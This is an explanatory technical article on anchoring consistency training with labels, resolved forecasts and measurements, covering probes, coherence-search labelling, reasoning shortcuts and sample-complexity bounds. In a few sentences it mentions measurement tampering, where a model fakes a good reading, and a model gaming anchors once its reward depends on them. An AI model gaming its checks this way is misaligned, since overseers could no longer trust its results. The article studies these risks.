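# Anchoring consistency training with sparse ground truth and resolved forecasts

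## What consistency training leaves open and what an anchor adds

Consistency training methods adjust a machine learning model so that its answers to related questions agree with one another. Because they compare the model's answers with each other, instead of with correct answers or human ratings as in ordinary training, they can use questions that nobody has answered yet. For example, suppose a language model gives a 70% chance of a recession next year and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of no recession. A reader who knows nothing about the economy can tell that at least one of these numbers is wrong, because they add up to 120%.

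The two numbers break a consistency constraint, which is a rule that relates a model's answers to one another and can be checked without knowing the right answer. Other constraints require the same answer when a question is reworded, or whatever opinion the user has voiced. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wrote such rules as implications. If a relation P holds between the inputs, a relation Q must hold between the true answers, so Q should also hold between the model's answers. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

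A consistency loss is a training penalty that grows as a model's answers violate such constraints more. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines it generally as the average distance between a model's outputs (or internal states) under two versions of the same input. The formula doesn't include a correct answer, which makes it appealing but also limits it. A complete set of answers that satisfies every constraint is a coherent solution, whether or not it is true, and training on agreement alone cannot distinguish a true coherent solution from a false one. The trainer needs an anchor to do that, meaning a case whose answer comes from outside the model.

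### Why train on agreement at all

Competent human judges are becoming scarce. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. A language model given correct labels reached 80%, but it did worse when prompted with the annotators' labels. The annotators were perfectly consistent, in that they never judged post A more likely than post B to be the man's and also B more likely than A, yet their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

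Checking a relation between answers often takes less skill than checking an answer. In chess, swapping the two players' positions gives an equivalent position, so an engine should evaluate both alike. An amateur can check whether it does, though no human could say what the right evaluation is. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) claim more generally in *Position* that judging whether two responses agree is substantially easier than producing consistent responses from scratch. They argue for this claim but do not measure it. It is clearly right for negations and mirrored chessboards, but less clearly so for looser relations such as paraphrase. Fluri and colleagues had to vet their paraphrased questions by hand because a reworded question can describe a different event.

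### The smallest example

For a statement A and its negation, the laws of probability require P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.01, 0.99) all satisfy this rule, as does any other pair of probabilities that sums to 1. A loss built on this rule alone is therefore zero for every such pair, and training can stop at any of them.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, met exactly this problem. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, leaves the language model as it is and fits a small classifier, a probe, to its internal activations. They append "Yes" to a question and read off the activations, do the same with "No", and have the probe turn each reading into a probability that the resulting statement is true. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version, the loss for one question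 is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term enforces the negation rule. The second rewards confidence, and Burns and colleagues added it because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies the first term perfectly. The table gives both terms for a few pairs, and its last column gives the squared error against one correct label, "A is true".

| P(A), P(not A) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Error against the label |
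|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only two pairs of values for $p^+$ and $p^-$ bring both unsupervised terms to zero, and each is the other with the values swapped. This swap leaves the formula unchanged, so further training on it cannot separate the two pairs. The anchor's label supplies the one bit needed to choose between them, but a wrong label would select the wrong pair just as decisively.

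The real method uses one probe for every question, so the mirror image flips all the answers together and turns a probe that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 10% of the time. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways round and kept the better accuracy, which requires labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also chose whichever orientation of their unsupervised probes gave the better score. Accuracy figures for such probes therefore depend on a small anchor, even though the probes are called unsupervised. Contrast-Consistent Search averaged 71.2% accuracy, so a single correctly labelled case, drawn at random, would point to the right orientation only about 71% of the time.

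Burns and colleagues describe how another constraint might replace the label. If the probe puts two statements in opposite clusters, one is true and the other false, whichever cluster is which. The claim that both are true (their conjunction) must then be false, so the cluster it lands in is the false one. The logic is sound, but it depends on the probe sorting conjunctions by their truth, and Burns and colleagues offer it only as possible in principle. It also rules out only the solution with true and false swapped. Most realistic problems have far more than two coherent solutions, since the beliefs of a consistent but mistaken person also obey the rules for "not" and "and". When Canavan and colleagues looked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method they tried tracked political leaning better than correctness.

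A similar result holds for text generators that start from noise and clean it up in steps. *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a constraint that ties the prediction made from a noisy text to the predictions made from cleaner versions of it. The paper proves that a predictor with one constant output satisfies this constraint, and that tying the clean end to real data leaves the correct solution as the single best one. That result assumes a large amount of real data, so it does not cover the case of a handful of labels.

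The best evidence for doing without anchors comes from Wen and colleagues. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another and that break no simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right. Without outside labels, it matched training on correct labels on a mathematics benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark, and it reached the same 80% on the blog posts. So searching for consistent labels can recover the truth when truth is the pattern the model has already learned best. They then built a task where the correct answer was not such a pattern, by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than guessing. The model needs outside labels to learn an arbitrary preference like this, so anchors would have to teach the concept as well as select it.

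### Two early versions of the idea

Training from constraints is older than today's language models. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) filmed 65 throws of an object and trained a network to output its height in each frame, without giving it any measured heights. The loss measured how far the outputs over five successive frames deviated from a parabola with the curvature expected under gravity. On new images, the outputs had a 90.1% correlation with hand-marked heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on such marks and an expected 12.1% for random output. But the network found the height only up to an additive constant, because shifting a parabola upwards doesn't change its curvature. One measured height would have been enough to determine that constant.

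Stewart and Ermon's second experiment trained a network to output the position of a walking man, under the constraint that his velocity is constant. A man who never moves satisfies this constraint, so the network always converged to a constant output until they rewarded spread and penalised positions outside the range 0 to 10. Even with these additions, the constraints can't distinguish the true positions from their mirror image, because replacing each position y with 10 − y keeps the velocity constant, the spread the same and the positions within the range. They report a correlation of 95.4% after fitting a scale and an offset to the true positions separately for each trajectory, so the fit served as an anchor after training instead of during it.

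Fluri and colleagues used constraints as a test for models whose answers humans can no longer grade. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of 175 events and of their negations, and the sum of the two differed from one by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases (52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo). Checks based on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, failed by a comparable margin 58.8% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but a side experiment remains more relevant. When GPT-4 was instructed to write out the opposite question and answer both, its negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving consistency on one constraint did not improve it on a related one, and accuracy is a separate matter. Fluri and colleagues were clear that passing simple checks does not show that a model can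 be trusted.

### Three kinds of anchor

Trusted labels, resolved forecasts and external measurements differ in ways that matter for training. A trusted label is an answer from a person or procedure that the trainer has reason to believe. A resolved forecast is one whose outcome is now known, so it can be scored. An external measurement is a reading from an instrument or an experiment.

| | Trusted label | Resolved forecast | External measurement |
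|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expert time on every case, more for harder cases | Low per outcome, once someone has written a question with a clear resolution rule | Often high for the apparatus, lower for each further reading |
| Delay | Usually short | Until the event: days to decades | As long as the experiment takes |
| Noise | Rater error, often shared between raters | Outcome usually clear, but one outcome reveals little about a probability | Instrument error; the reading may only stand in for the quantity of interest |
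| Exposure to manipulation | A persuasive wrong answer can win over the rater | People may act on the forecast and change the event | A model with access to the apparatus can alter the reading |

Labels are the fastest of the three to obtain, but the least reliable on tasks beyond the rater's ability, where consistency training is most attractive. More careful labeling also costs more money. For one dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, Wen and colleagues trained on labels from one annotator each but used a majority vote of four for the test labels. For mathematics, they had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verify the intermediate steps of each solution. Such a label comes from outside the model being trained, but the two models may well share blind spots.

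Resolved forecasts avoid the rater's limits, because nobody has to be cleverer than the model to see who won an election. The model also cannot copy the answer, because it does not exist yet when the model makes its forecast. This protection fails if the event happened before the end of the model's training data, and Fluri and colleagues dropped negation questions resolving before 2025 for fear of such leakage. Forecasts cannot be scored until the questions resolve, and some of their questions ran to 2050. They also point out that a prediction can influence the event it is about. If a forecast of a bank failure causes a run that makes the bank fail, the forecast will be scored as correct even though it may have been wrong when the model made it.

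Measurements seldom capture exactly what the trainer wants, even though they look the most objective. Stewart and Ermon, for example, marked heights in pixels because heights in metres would have required knowing the distance from the camera to the object. Models that act in the world bring a worse problem called measurement tampering, in which the model makes a measurement look good without achieving what it was meant to measure.

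An anchor of any kind can be a training anchor, which enters the loss, or an audit anchor, which is kept out of the loss and used to test the model after training. The same case cannot safely serve as both. Some anchors should be held back for auditing because, as Canavan and colleagues explain, an unsupervised method can fail silently until the failure is catastrophic when nobody has labels for the real task.

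### Scoring a forecast against its outcome

A label on a settled question can go straight into the loss, but a resolved forecast takes more care because the model stated a probability and the outcome is yes or no. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when it states its true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

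To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, with belief q and stated probability p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and this is smallest at p = q. Leave out the squaring and the incentive breaks: the plain difference between forecast and outcome averages 0.42 for the honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for false certainty, so exaggeration wins.

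The confidence term from the smallest example has the same fault when applied to forecasts. It gives a penalty of 0.09 to a well-founded 0.7 and 0.3 and no penalty to 1 and 0. That is reasonable for "Are cats mammals?" but wrong for whether there will be a recession next year. A forecasting model therefore has to train without the term. Every coherent pair of values is then allowed again, and only the outcomes can distinguish among them. This takes many outcomes, because a single event that happens rules out only a forecast of zero. If the right probability is 0.7, stating 0.6 worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while the score of a single 0.7 forecast is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

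Whether anchoring is practical therefore depends on two questions. The first is how many anchors a given set of constraints needs, since each one takes expert time or a long wait and some are wrong. The second is how the people training a model can keep it from gaming the anchors once its reward depends on matching them.

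## Listing the coherent solutions that remain

The number of anchors a problem needs depends on what its constraints leave undetermined. We can find this by drawing a constraint graph, with a dot for each statement and a line between any two statements that a constraint relates. Statements joined by lines, directly or through other statements, form a connected group. An anchor can settle other statements in its own group but gives no information about other groups.

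### Six statements in three pairs

Suppose there are six true-or-false statements, A to F. A and B must have the same answer, C and D must have opposite answers, and E and F must have the same answer. We can list the coherent solutions by trying both answers for one statement in each pair and working out the other from the constraint. If A is true, B is true, and if A is false, B is false, so that pair has two solutions. Each of the other pairs also has two. The choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 64 possible sets of answers satisfy every constraint.

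An anchor on A also settles B and leaves four solutions. Adding anchors on C and E leaves one. Placement matters, because anchors on A, B and C would leave E and F unsettled. The anchor on B would expose a wrong label on A, but it wouldn't reduce the number of solutions further.

Now add the constraint that B and C have the same answer.

| Constraints | Connected groups | Coherent solutions | Anchors needed |
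|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 64 | 6 |
| The three pairs | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| The three pairs, and B same as C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The new line joins two groups, so the trainer needs one fewer anchor. A line within a group doesn't change the number needed. For example, A and D must already be opposite, so a constraint requiring this would be redundant. A constraint that A and D are the same would leave no solution, which is a warning that a rule is false. "Same" and "opposite" constraints can never reduce a solvable problem to one solution, however many the trainer adds. Flipping every answer in a group still satisfies every constraint, so each group needs at least one anchor.

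### Implications work in one direction

Many natural constraints are weaker than "same" or "opposite". Let A be "the bridge is closed for the whole of May" and B be "the bridge is closed on 3 May". A implies B, which rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. Three solutions remain, and how many of them an anchor rules out depends on whether the anchored statement is true or false.

| Anchor | What follows |
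|---|---|
| A is true | B is true |
| A is false | Nothing about B |
| B is true | Nothing about A |
| B is false | A is false |

Having an expert check A may therefore also settle B or reveal nothing about it, and there is no way to know which in advance. This also causes a problem in training. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can satisfy "P implies Q" by always predicting that P is false. The rule then places no constraint on Q, and the network never learns to recognise it.

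### Forecasts leave a continuum

When the answers are probabilities instead of true or false, we can no longer list every solution. Each of the eight solutions above is a possible world, meaning one complete way things could turn out. We can divide a total probability of 1 among these worlds in any way, then compute each statement's probability by adding the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. The resulting forecasts always satisfy the constraints.

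For the six statements, this means that P(A) = P(B), P(C) = 1 − P(D) and P(E) = P(F). Three numbers remain free, each between 0 and 1, so the coherent forecasts fill a cube with the eight true-or-false solutions at its corners. If the model also has to forecast combinations such as "A and C", it has seven free numbers, because it assigns a weight to each of the eight solutions and the weights must sum to 1. The link between B and C removes one dimension from the cube but still leaves infinitely many forecasts. The implication is even looser because it requires only that P(A) is no greater than P(B), so a forecast of 30% for A allows anything from 30% to 100% for B.

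Once a forecast resolves, we know whether A happened, and therefore whether B happened. But a single outcome is weak evidence about the right probability, so one resolved forecast per group is not enough to select a point in the cube.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers have studied leftover solutions most closely in neuro-symbolic learning. A neuro-symbolic system uses a neural network to turn raw input, such as an image, into named concepts, then applies logical rules to those concepts to derive an answer. The trainer usually has correct answers but no labels for the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts.

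In their example, a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such shortcuts, gives an example with few enough solutions to list. A network reads images of digits one at a time, and the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. In the constraint graph, 4 and 5 form one group and 2 and 3 another. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are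 wrong. The survey then adds 5 + 3 = 8, which joins the groups and cuts the 60 readings to six, and 5 + 5 = 10, which leaves only the correct one.

Both works count shortcuts with essentially the same formula. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that derives the final answer. The number of shortcuts is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1 .$$

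The number of shortcuts is the number of ways to read the inputs without ever changing the final answer, minus one for the correct way. Suppose the input is two bits and the answer is whether they differ. The network can confuse 00 with 11, or 01 with 10, without changing any answer. Each of the four inputs therefore has two acceptable readings, which makes 2⁴ = 16 maps and 15 shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Burns and colleagues' probe could not rule out this same reversal.

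The count grows quickly when many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, because M such combinations multiply it by M to the power M. In a simplified driving task with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), one of the eight combinations allows the car to go and seven require it to stop. The formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 readings, of which one is correct. This count includes only networks that use a single reading. In systems based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of two perfect readings is also perfect, although some networks cannot represent every mixture. So even these discrete problems can have a continuum of solutions.

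### Why counting groups is not always enough

For "same" and "opposite" rules, the number of groups determines the number of solutions. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) show that other rules need more care. Suppose three images show the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each digit must be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The graph is connected, but it has three solutions: (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). A quick test that swaps two digits finds no other valid solution, because the alternatives rotate all three digits at once. Anchoring any one of the images leaves only one solution.

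The drawing can also mislead when it leaves out a rule. In another of their examples, four images show the digits 0 to 3. The first and fourth must sum to 3, as must the second and third, and each digit must appear exactly once. This last rule links the two pairs, but the drawing has no line for it, so they appear as separate groups. The problem has eight solutions, and an anchor on one image leaves two. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its worked enumeration gives two.) If the trainer dropped the last rule, there would be 4 × 4 = 16 solutions.

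For larger problems, Takemura and colleagues give the rules to a logic solver, forbid the intended solution, and have the solver search for any other. They prove that deciding whether the intended solution is the only one is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the alternatives, they prove, is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder. Their searches, capped at 10,000 alternatives, still took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. Four tasks with handwritten digits had between 1 and 35 alternatives when several outputs could share a concept. The other four, including two driving tasks with 21 concepts, reached the cap. Those four used only a few synthetic examples each, so a full training set might leave fewer alternatives.

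### How often training finds a shortcut

False solutions matter because training often finds one of them instead of the true one. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on every possible combination of concepts, until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. When the task was to tell whether the sum of three bits was odd or even, all of the models learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two digits, between 82.9% and 100% did. None learned a shortcut on either task when the network processed each bit or digit separately.

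That remedy failed when the data were less complete. With only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in training, each with two even or two odd digits, the systems scored 85.1 to 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.1 to 0.3 on the digits. A user who checked only the sums would have thought the best system was almost flawless.

Marconato and colleagues then added some correct concept labels, which serve as anchors. In two of the three systems the digit score stayed below 1, and in the third it rose to 21.5. When they also rewarded the network for using all the digits about equally often, the three scores rose to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6. Training can therefore remain stuck at a false solution that the anchors exclude in theory. The 2025 survey gives one reason, which is that a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and get the rest wrong, so in the worst case it needs labels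 for every combination.

These systems are small, and most of them apply exact logic that a language model doesn't have. But according to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), the problem also affects ordinary neural networks without a built-in logic layer when their training loss penalises broken rules, which is close to what a consistency loss does. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that, in general, correct final answers alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

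### What selects a solution when no anchor does

Training has to end somewhere, even when the rules allow thousands of solutions. In a pretrained language model, the solution it reaches tends to follow whichever concept is most salient to the model, meaning the pattern it most readily uses to predict one label from others. Internal Coherence Maximization, the label-searching algorithm of Wen and colleagues, relies on this openly. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

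$$U(D) = w \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled cases}) - I(D).$$

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels, which is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label given all the other cases and their labels. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a rule, and w sets the relative weight of the two terms.

A four-statement example from the paper shows what each term does. One statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is that hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code. The other two are the reverse of these. The rules make the statements in each pair opposites, so the graph has two groups and four coherent solutions. No rule connects the two pairs, but when honesty is labelled as more harmless, the model predicts the same for correct code. This leaves the right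 labelling and its mirror image, and the model assigns the right one a higher probability because of what it has learned about harmlessness. The pretrained model therefore supplies both the link between the pairs and the anchor that picks the right labelling, and neither has been checked against anything outside the model.

The algorithm begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and fixes any labels that break the rules. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The starting labels have little influence. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, and entirely wrong ones caused only a moderate drop. Because the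 algorithm can relabel its starting cases, a few correct starting labels will not anchor it to the right solution unless the trainer fixes them in place.

On GSM8K-verification, where the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% using correct labels. On TruthfulQA they reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. Contrast-Consistent Search reached 67.0% and 63.0%, even though they picked its best layer and orientation. Mutual predictability seems to account for most of their method's accuracy, since removing the consistency rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. But without those rules, their search almost always gave every case the same label on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers.

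The poem test shows what happens when the wanted concept isn't salient. The hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun, but Wen and colleagues told the model only to judge which poem was better. The single rule was that two poems cannot each be better than the other, so every pair formed its own group, and n pairs had 2ⁿ coherent solutions. Preferring poems that mention the sun was one of them, but neither the rule nor the model's idea of a good poem favoured it, so the algorithm could only guess. Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, so it does not show how often real tasks fail this way.

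### How much simpler methods achieve

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the algorithm matter in a comparison published on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of that gap, because even a wrongly labelled example shows the model the kind of question and how to phrase an answer. A second method corrected the model's own predictions to follow the consistency rules, then fed them back to it as examples. It closed between 83% and 100% of the gap without directly optimising mutual predictability.

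These results weaken the case that an elaborate search for coherence discovers the truth. On these datasets the model already had the right concept, and almost any prompt that pointed to the task elicited it. The gains from label-free training also mostly disappeared with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 cases to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points. Most of the label-free methods they tried gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization at that size. They think the model probably learns something new in larger training runs, which it cannot do from labels drawn from its existing knowledge.

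Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". For four conflicting answers to one question, this rule allows five solutions: all false, or any one of them true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the actual rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. If all four answers are false, that rule allows only "all true" and "all false", so a model that correctly labels one obviously wrong answer also gets the other three right. Because the constraint contained information from the correct labels, the 90.9% is weaker evidence for learning without labels than it first appears. The leak does not affect the mathematics result.

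The algorithm was also hard to reproduce. Using settings that the original team confirmed, Shrivastava and colleagues saw label accuracy on the chatbot preferences climb to about 75% and then collapse to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 cases. Stopping the search at its peak would have required correct labels, which a truly unsupervised user doesn't have.

All the datasets in the comparison were favourable, with roughly equal numbers of true and false cases and no common feature more salient than the truth. The same group reports that label-free methods do significantly worse in more realistic settings, where mistaken human beliefs can be consistent and salient.

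## How many anchors are needed

Constraints that connect every answer to every other can still leave two solutions, the truth and its exact opposite, as they did for Burns and colleagues' probe. One anchor is then enough if its label is certain to be correct. More anchors are needed if labels can be wrong or if more solutions remain, and the number rises most if a false solution gets nearly every answer right.

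### Choosing between a solution and its mirror image

Suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A single label then selects the mirror image 20% of the time. The trainer can reduce this risk by labelling several cases and keeping the solution that agrees with most of the labels. With 13 labels, the majority points the wrong way only if at least seven labels are wrong. The chance of exactly k wrong labels is the number of ways to pick k labels out of 13, multiplied by 0.2 for each wrong label and 0.8 for each correct one. Adding the chances for seven or more gives

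$$\sum_{k=7}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{13-k}\approx 0.0070 .$$

Most of this, about 0.0058, comes from the case where exactly seven labels are wrong. Thirteen is the smallest odd number of labels that brings the risk below 1%.

| Labels | Chance that the majority selects the wrong solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 13 | 0.7% |

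Less reliable labels make this much more expensive. With labels that are right only 60% of the time, like those of Wen and colleagues' blog-post annotators, the trainer would need more than 130. The better solution may also contain mistakes of its own. At the 71.2% accuracy of Burns and colleagues' probe, for example, it takes 27 perfect labels to get the risk below 1%. If the labels are also wrong 20% of the time, a label and the correctly oriented probe agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.712 + 0.2 × 0.288 = 0.627, which raises the number to about 80. (Resolved forecasts are weaker evidence still when two forecasters state similar probabilities.)

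These figures hold only if the raters' errors are independent. If 13 people share a misconception, asking all of them about one case gives little more information than asking one. Shared errors are worse when more than two solutions remain, because one solution may be the raters' mistaken view. That solution would match every label while the truth matched only 80% of them, so more labels from the same raters would make the wrong choice more certain.

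### Why a few labels can go a long way

Statisticians studied this problem in the 1990s as part of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Mey and Loog (2019) survey the theory in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, including a classic result by Castelli and Cover (1995). Castelli and Cover assumed that each case belongs to one of two classes, each with its own distribution of observations, and that only one pair of distributions could have produced the observed mixture, a property known as identifiability. With unlimited unlabelled data, a learner can then work out both distributions exactly, and needs labels only to learn which class each one belongs to.

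Let f₁ and f₂ be the densities of the two classes, η the share of cases in the first class, and n the number of labels. The extra error compared with the best possible classifier is then at most

$$\exp\left(n \ln\left(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{f_1(x)f_2(x)}\,dx\right)+o(n)\right),$$

where o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. If the classes are equally common, the expression inside the logarithm is just the integral, which measures how much the classes overlap. It is 0 if they never overlap and 1 if they are identical. With an overlap of 0.8, each label multiplies the bound by about 0.8, so about three more labels halve it. In ordinary supervised learning, the error above the best achievable typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many labels.

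Castelli and Cover's result requires a lot of unlabelled data. Their 1996 paper assumes that the two densities are known, but not the classes' proportions or which density belongs to which class. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the error then still falls exponentially with the number of labels n, but only if the number of unlabelled cases grows faster than eⁿ. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no exact requirement for a particular n, but e¹³ is about 440,000 and e²⁰ is about 485 million. It may be possible to collect that many cases if they are questions a computer can generate, but not if they are patients with a rare disease.

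*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that Castelli and Cover's argument does not apply to more than two classes, because the learner must find the right matching (permutation) of names to classes. Ten classes have 10! = 3,628,800 possible matchings. If the classes are equally common and never overlap, a trainer needs about 19 random labels on average to see nine of the classes, and can then name the tenth by elimination.

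Assuming identifiability is harder to defend than assuming plentiful data. Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010), object that it essentially leaves only one natural distinction in the data, while real data usually allow several. For example, Canavan and colleagues' political statements can be sorted by correctness or by leaning. A handful of labels that mostly fit both distinctions would not be enough to tell which one the model had learned.

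### Counting the solutions that remain

A more general approach is to count the solutions that satisfy the constraints and calculate how many anchors are needed to reject the bad ones. Let C be a finite set of coherent solutions that includes the truth. The trainer draws m cases at random, obtains correct labels for them, and keeps any solution that matches all the labels. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of wrong answers and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a solution worse than that.

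Take a false solution that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. Each random anchor has a chance of more than ε of exposing it, so it matches all m anchors with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |C| such solutions, so the chance that any of them matches every anchor is below |C|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|C|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

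Suppose a model must answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ candidate solutions. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 1,450 anchors. If constraints reduce the candidates to 2¹⁰, the bound falls to (6.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 200. Each time the constraints halve the number of candidates, the bound falls by (ln 2)/ε, or about 14 anchors.

The first figure exceeds the number of questions because random draws can repeat a case. With a fixed list of 100 questions, labeling them all would take less work. The bound is more useful when the candidates are general rules for answering a practically unlimited supply of questions.

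Balcan and Blum's framework supplies the theory for this saving. They start with a class of candidate functions and add a notion of compatibility, which measures how well each function fits the unlabelled data. A consistency constraint is one such notion. A candidate's unlabelled error rate is the share of cases on which it breaks the constraint. The trainer discards candidates that break the constraint on a sample of unlabelled cases, then uses labels to choose among the rest.

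Since both steps rely on samples, Balcan and Blum split the acceptable risk δ between them, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). They also count every candidate that breaks the constraint on at most a share ε of cases, since a finite sample can miss rare violations. If 2¹⁰ of the original 2¹⁰⁰ candidates meet this looser test, their theorem gives 213 labelled cases and 1,461 unlabelled ones. The constraint therefore replaces most of the original requirement of about 1,450 labelled cases with a similar number of unlabelled ones.

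One of their examples uses the connected groups of the previous section. Suppose every word in a set of documents indicates either a positive or a negative label, and no document contains both kinds of word. The algorithm links two words if they occur in the same document. All words in a connected group must be of the same kind, so k groups leave 2ᵏ solutions, and the trainer can count the groups before collecting (1/ε)(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) labels. If two labels contradict each other within a group, the algorithm stops and reports failure. If every document contains just one word, each word is its own group and the unlabelled data don't help.

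### How loose the bound is

The bound covers the worst case, where every false solution barely reaches the error rate ε. For a solution and its mirror image, |C| = 2 and the formula gives 74 anchors at ε = δ = 0.05, although one correct label is enough to tell them apart. The gap is proportionally smaller for the six statements in three pairs. Three well-placed anchors determine all the answers, and 11 random draws have at least a 95% chance of reaching every pair, but the formula gives 102. Part of this gap comes from setting ε at 5%, although any false solution to that problem is wrong on at least two of the six statements. With ε = 1/3, the formula gives 16.

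Balcan and Blum show how a single label can be enough in a more realistic problem. A web page, for instance, has two views, the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Suppose either view is enough to classify a page, and the two views are independent once its class is known. Then a classifier that almost always gives the same answer for both views must be close to the truth, close to its exact opposite, or nearly constant at "yes" or "no". The learner can recognise the nearly constant classifiers without labels by checking how often they answer "yes". If it finds any other classifier that almost always agrees across the two views, it can use one label to choose between that classifier and its opposite, given enough unlabelled data.

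That result also requires the truth to satisfy the constraint completely. Balcan and Blum warn that if this is "more of a 'hope' than a belief", the trainer needs about 1/ε additional labels to validate the chosen solution. Validating a solution often takes more labels than selecting it. One label might select the right solution, but the trainer needs 59 correct labels for a 95% chance of catching a solution that is wrong 5% of the time (ε = 0.05).

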